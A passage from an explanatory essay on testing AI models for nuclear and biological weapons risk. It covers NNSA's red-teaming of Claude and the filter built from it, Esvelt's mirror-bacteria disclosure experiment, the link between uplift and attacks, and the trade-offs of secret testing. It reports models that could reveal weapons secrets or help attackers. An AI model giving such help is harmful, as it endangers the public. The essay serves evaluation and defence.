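Developers also have trouble marking answers about nuclear weapons. A company whose staff can't see classified information may not know whether a model's answer is nonsense or a real secret. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia National Laboratories says commercial models often do badly on questions relevant to the laboratories' work because they don't have access to the specialised data. Without that data, a model is less likely to repeat a secret, but it might still work one out from public science.

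The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, has staff who can grade models' answers on nuclear weapons. It began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. That October, the White House issued a memorandum directing the Department of Energy to lead the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk through NNSA, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

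After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic built a filter from the list and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts. The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

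Those three figures are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and the filter could raise no false alarms on 80 prompts even if its true false-alarm rate were as high as 3.6%. As with the biology filters, a rate like that would produce many false alarms in real use. Anthropic did find some after deploying the filter, when news from the Middle East led to a surge in conversations about nuclear weapons. A further step that reviewed flagged conversations together correctly identified these false alarms.

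The partnership shows that a government can turn secret knowledge into a practical safeguard without publishing it. But the public has learned much more about the filter than about the models. Firstpost reported in November 2024 that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any findings from the tests, and the company's later account of the filter doesn't include any either. The public can't infer the results from this silence, which would be expected whether the models had proved useless to a weapons designer or alarming.

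### A threat that was about to become public

It is hard to publish a test of whether models can reveal a new threat. If the answer is already on the web, a model may just repeat it, and if it isn't, publishing the test gives it away. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and co-founder of SecureBio, avoided both problems in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025). He knew that a 299-page report on the dangers of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, would come out in December 2024. He ran his experiment just before the report was published, so he could mark the models' responses against an expert answer they couldn't have seen.

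Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria. Esvelt randomly assigned ten of them to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two to use web search alone. On a 100-point scale, the people with the model averaged 28.5 and the other two averaged 43.5. A 2010 magazine article scored 36. The model often made confident mistakes early on, and people mostly accepted them.

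Two people are too few for a control group. There are 66 ways to choose 2 people out of 12, so even if those two had ranked first and second, a standard two-sided rank test would have given a P value of 0.03. Any less extreme result would have missed the usual threshold for significance.

Esvelt, who had helped write the report, questioned the models himself while trying not to give the answer away. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary scored 80, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku's scored 5. Esvelt suggests that models pass through four stages. At first they can't reason about a threat. Later they can reason about it with someone who already knows about it, then with an expert who doesn't, and finally with an unskilled person.

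If that is right, biologists who privately know of a threat could give early warning by questioning each new model in a secure facility. Esvelt also proposes using some AI models to do the questioning and others, trained to recognise a particular secret threat, to read the transcripts.

The evidence for the stages is slight, since it comes from one threat and two models, and Esvelt can't rule out having given hints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the marking, so it may have favoured its own phrasing. Esvelt cautions that a later model could skip a stage, and the warning would then come too late. The method is also hard to repeat in public because it requires a serious threat that experts have studied thoroughly and are about to announce.

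### Why uplift does not convert into attacks

Suppose a trial finds that a model doubles novices' chance of completing some laboratory work. It is tempting to conclude that the number of attacks will double. But the number of successful attacks depends on several things:

attacks = people who try × chance of getting materials and premises × chance of doing the technical work × chance of avoiding detection

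Trials have tested people in practice on only part of the technical work. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials. Gupta and colleagues asked participants to plan purchases and ways to avoid the police, but not to carry out those plans. Their participants also played people who had already decided to attack, so the trial can't show how many such people exist.

Multiplying would still work if the other terms stayed the same and the trial's result applied to everyone who reached the laboratory, but neither is likely. Suppose 20 people a year get materials and premises, and the model raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10%. If all 20 are novices, successes double from one to two. But the people who can equip a laboratory may mostly be trained scientists, who would succeed half the time without the model. If all 20 are scientists and the model raises their success rate to 55%,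 successes rise from 10 to 11, an increase of only 10%.

The increase could also be larger than the trial suggests. If the model helps novices find suppliers too, and 40 of them get materials instead of 20, successes rise from one to four. The trial result is the same in all three cases.

AI could make attackers harder or easier to detect. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than production, which is what most tests cover. A model might give good advice on staying hidden, but using a company's model leaves a record, unlike reading a textbook. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer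 leaves no such record with a developer.

Deaths are even harder to estimate than the number of attacks, because a single attack can kill more people than all the others combined. If 99 attacks kill ten people each and one kills a million, the average is about 10,000 deaths per attack. A model that made the small attacks twice as common would add only 990 deaths, far fewer than the expected increase from a model that slightly raised the chance of the largest attack.

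Measured uplift is still useful for comparing models and for deciding which kinds of help most need a safeguard. Anyone who uses it to forecast attacks has to estimate the other factors by judgement, and should publish those estimates separately so that readers can substitute their own.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Publishing a transcript in which a model corrects an attacker's plan would give every reader the correction. Even a table of where participants failed could show an attacker which steps to get help with. Closed testing also lets government specialists compare a model's answers with classified knowledge. For nuclear weapons design, there is probably no acceptable alternative to closed testing.

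The main drawback of secret tests is that outsiders can't find mistakes in them. Rodriguez and colleagues could show that bad plans had caused many of the failures in the Active Site trial only because they had the participants' conversations and notebooks. Ho and Berg could question Anthropic's threshold of five times the control group's score because the company had published it. Secret tests presumably contain similar errors, and fewer people can notice them.

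*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that a trial's result depends on who takes part, how long they get and which tasks they do, and that people often act on results without knowing when a study's assumptions no longer hold. If a government discloses only that it tested a model and found the risk acceptable, readers get none of these details. Developers also have reasons other than security to disclose little, and secrecy makes it hard to tell why they left something out.

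Much of the missing information, such as the number of participants and the time limit, would not help an attacker. CSIS recommends disclosing enough about methods and limitations for an audit without publishing instructions for misuse. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its full risk assessment, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the scope of its redactions.

Outside specialists could read the withheld methods under a confidentiality agreement or a security clearance and publish their opinion. They could check whether the proxy task resembled the real one, whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the scores. Testers could make the last check easier by giving the pass mark to a third party before they start.

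The Frontier Model Forum wants to develop nuclear evaluations that use no classified information. NNSA could check such a test by running it and a classified one on the same models, then announcing only whether both ranked the models in the same order. If they did, developers would have a test they could run themselves, with some evidence that it measured the right thing.

Outside review is limited because reviewers can judge only the material they receive, and many people with the right clearance work for the government that ran the test. Reviewers would also need to be free to publish disagreements, because the public has little reason to trust a result if reviewers can only approve it or stay silent.
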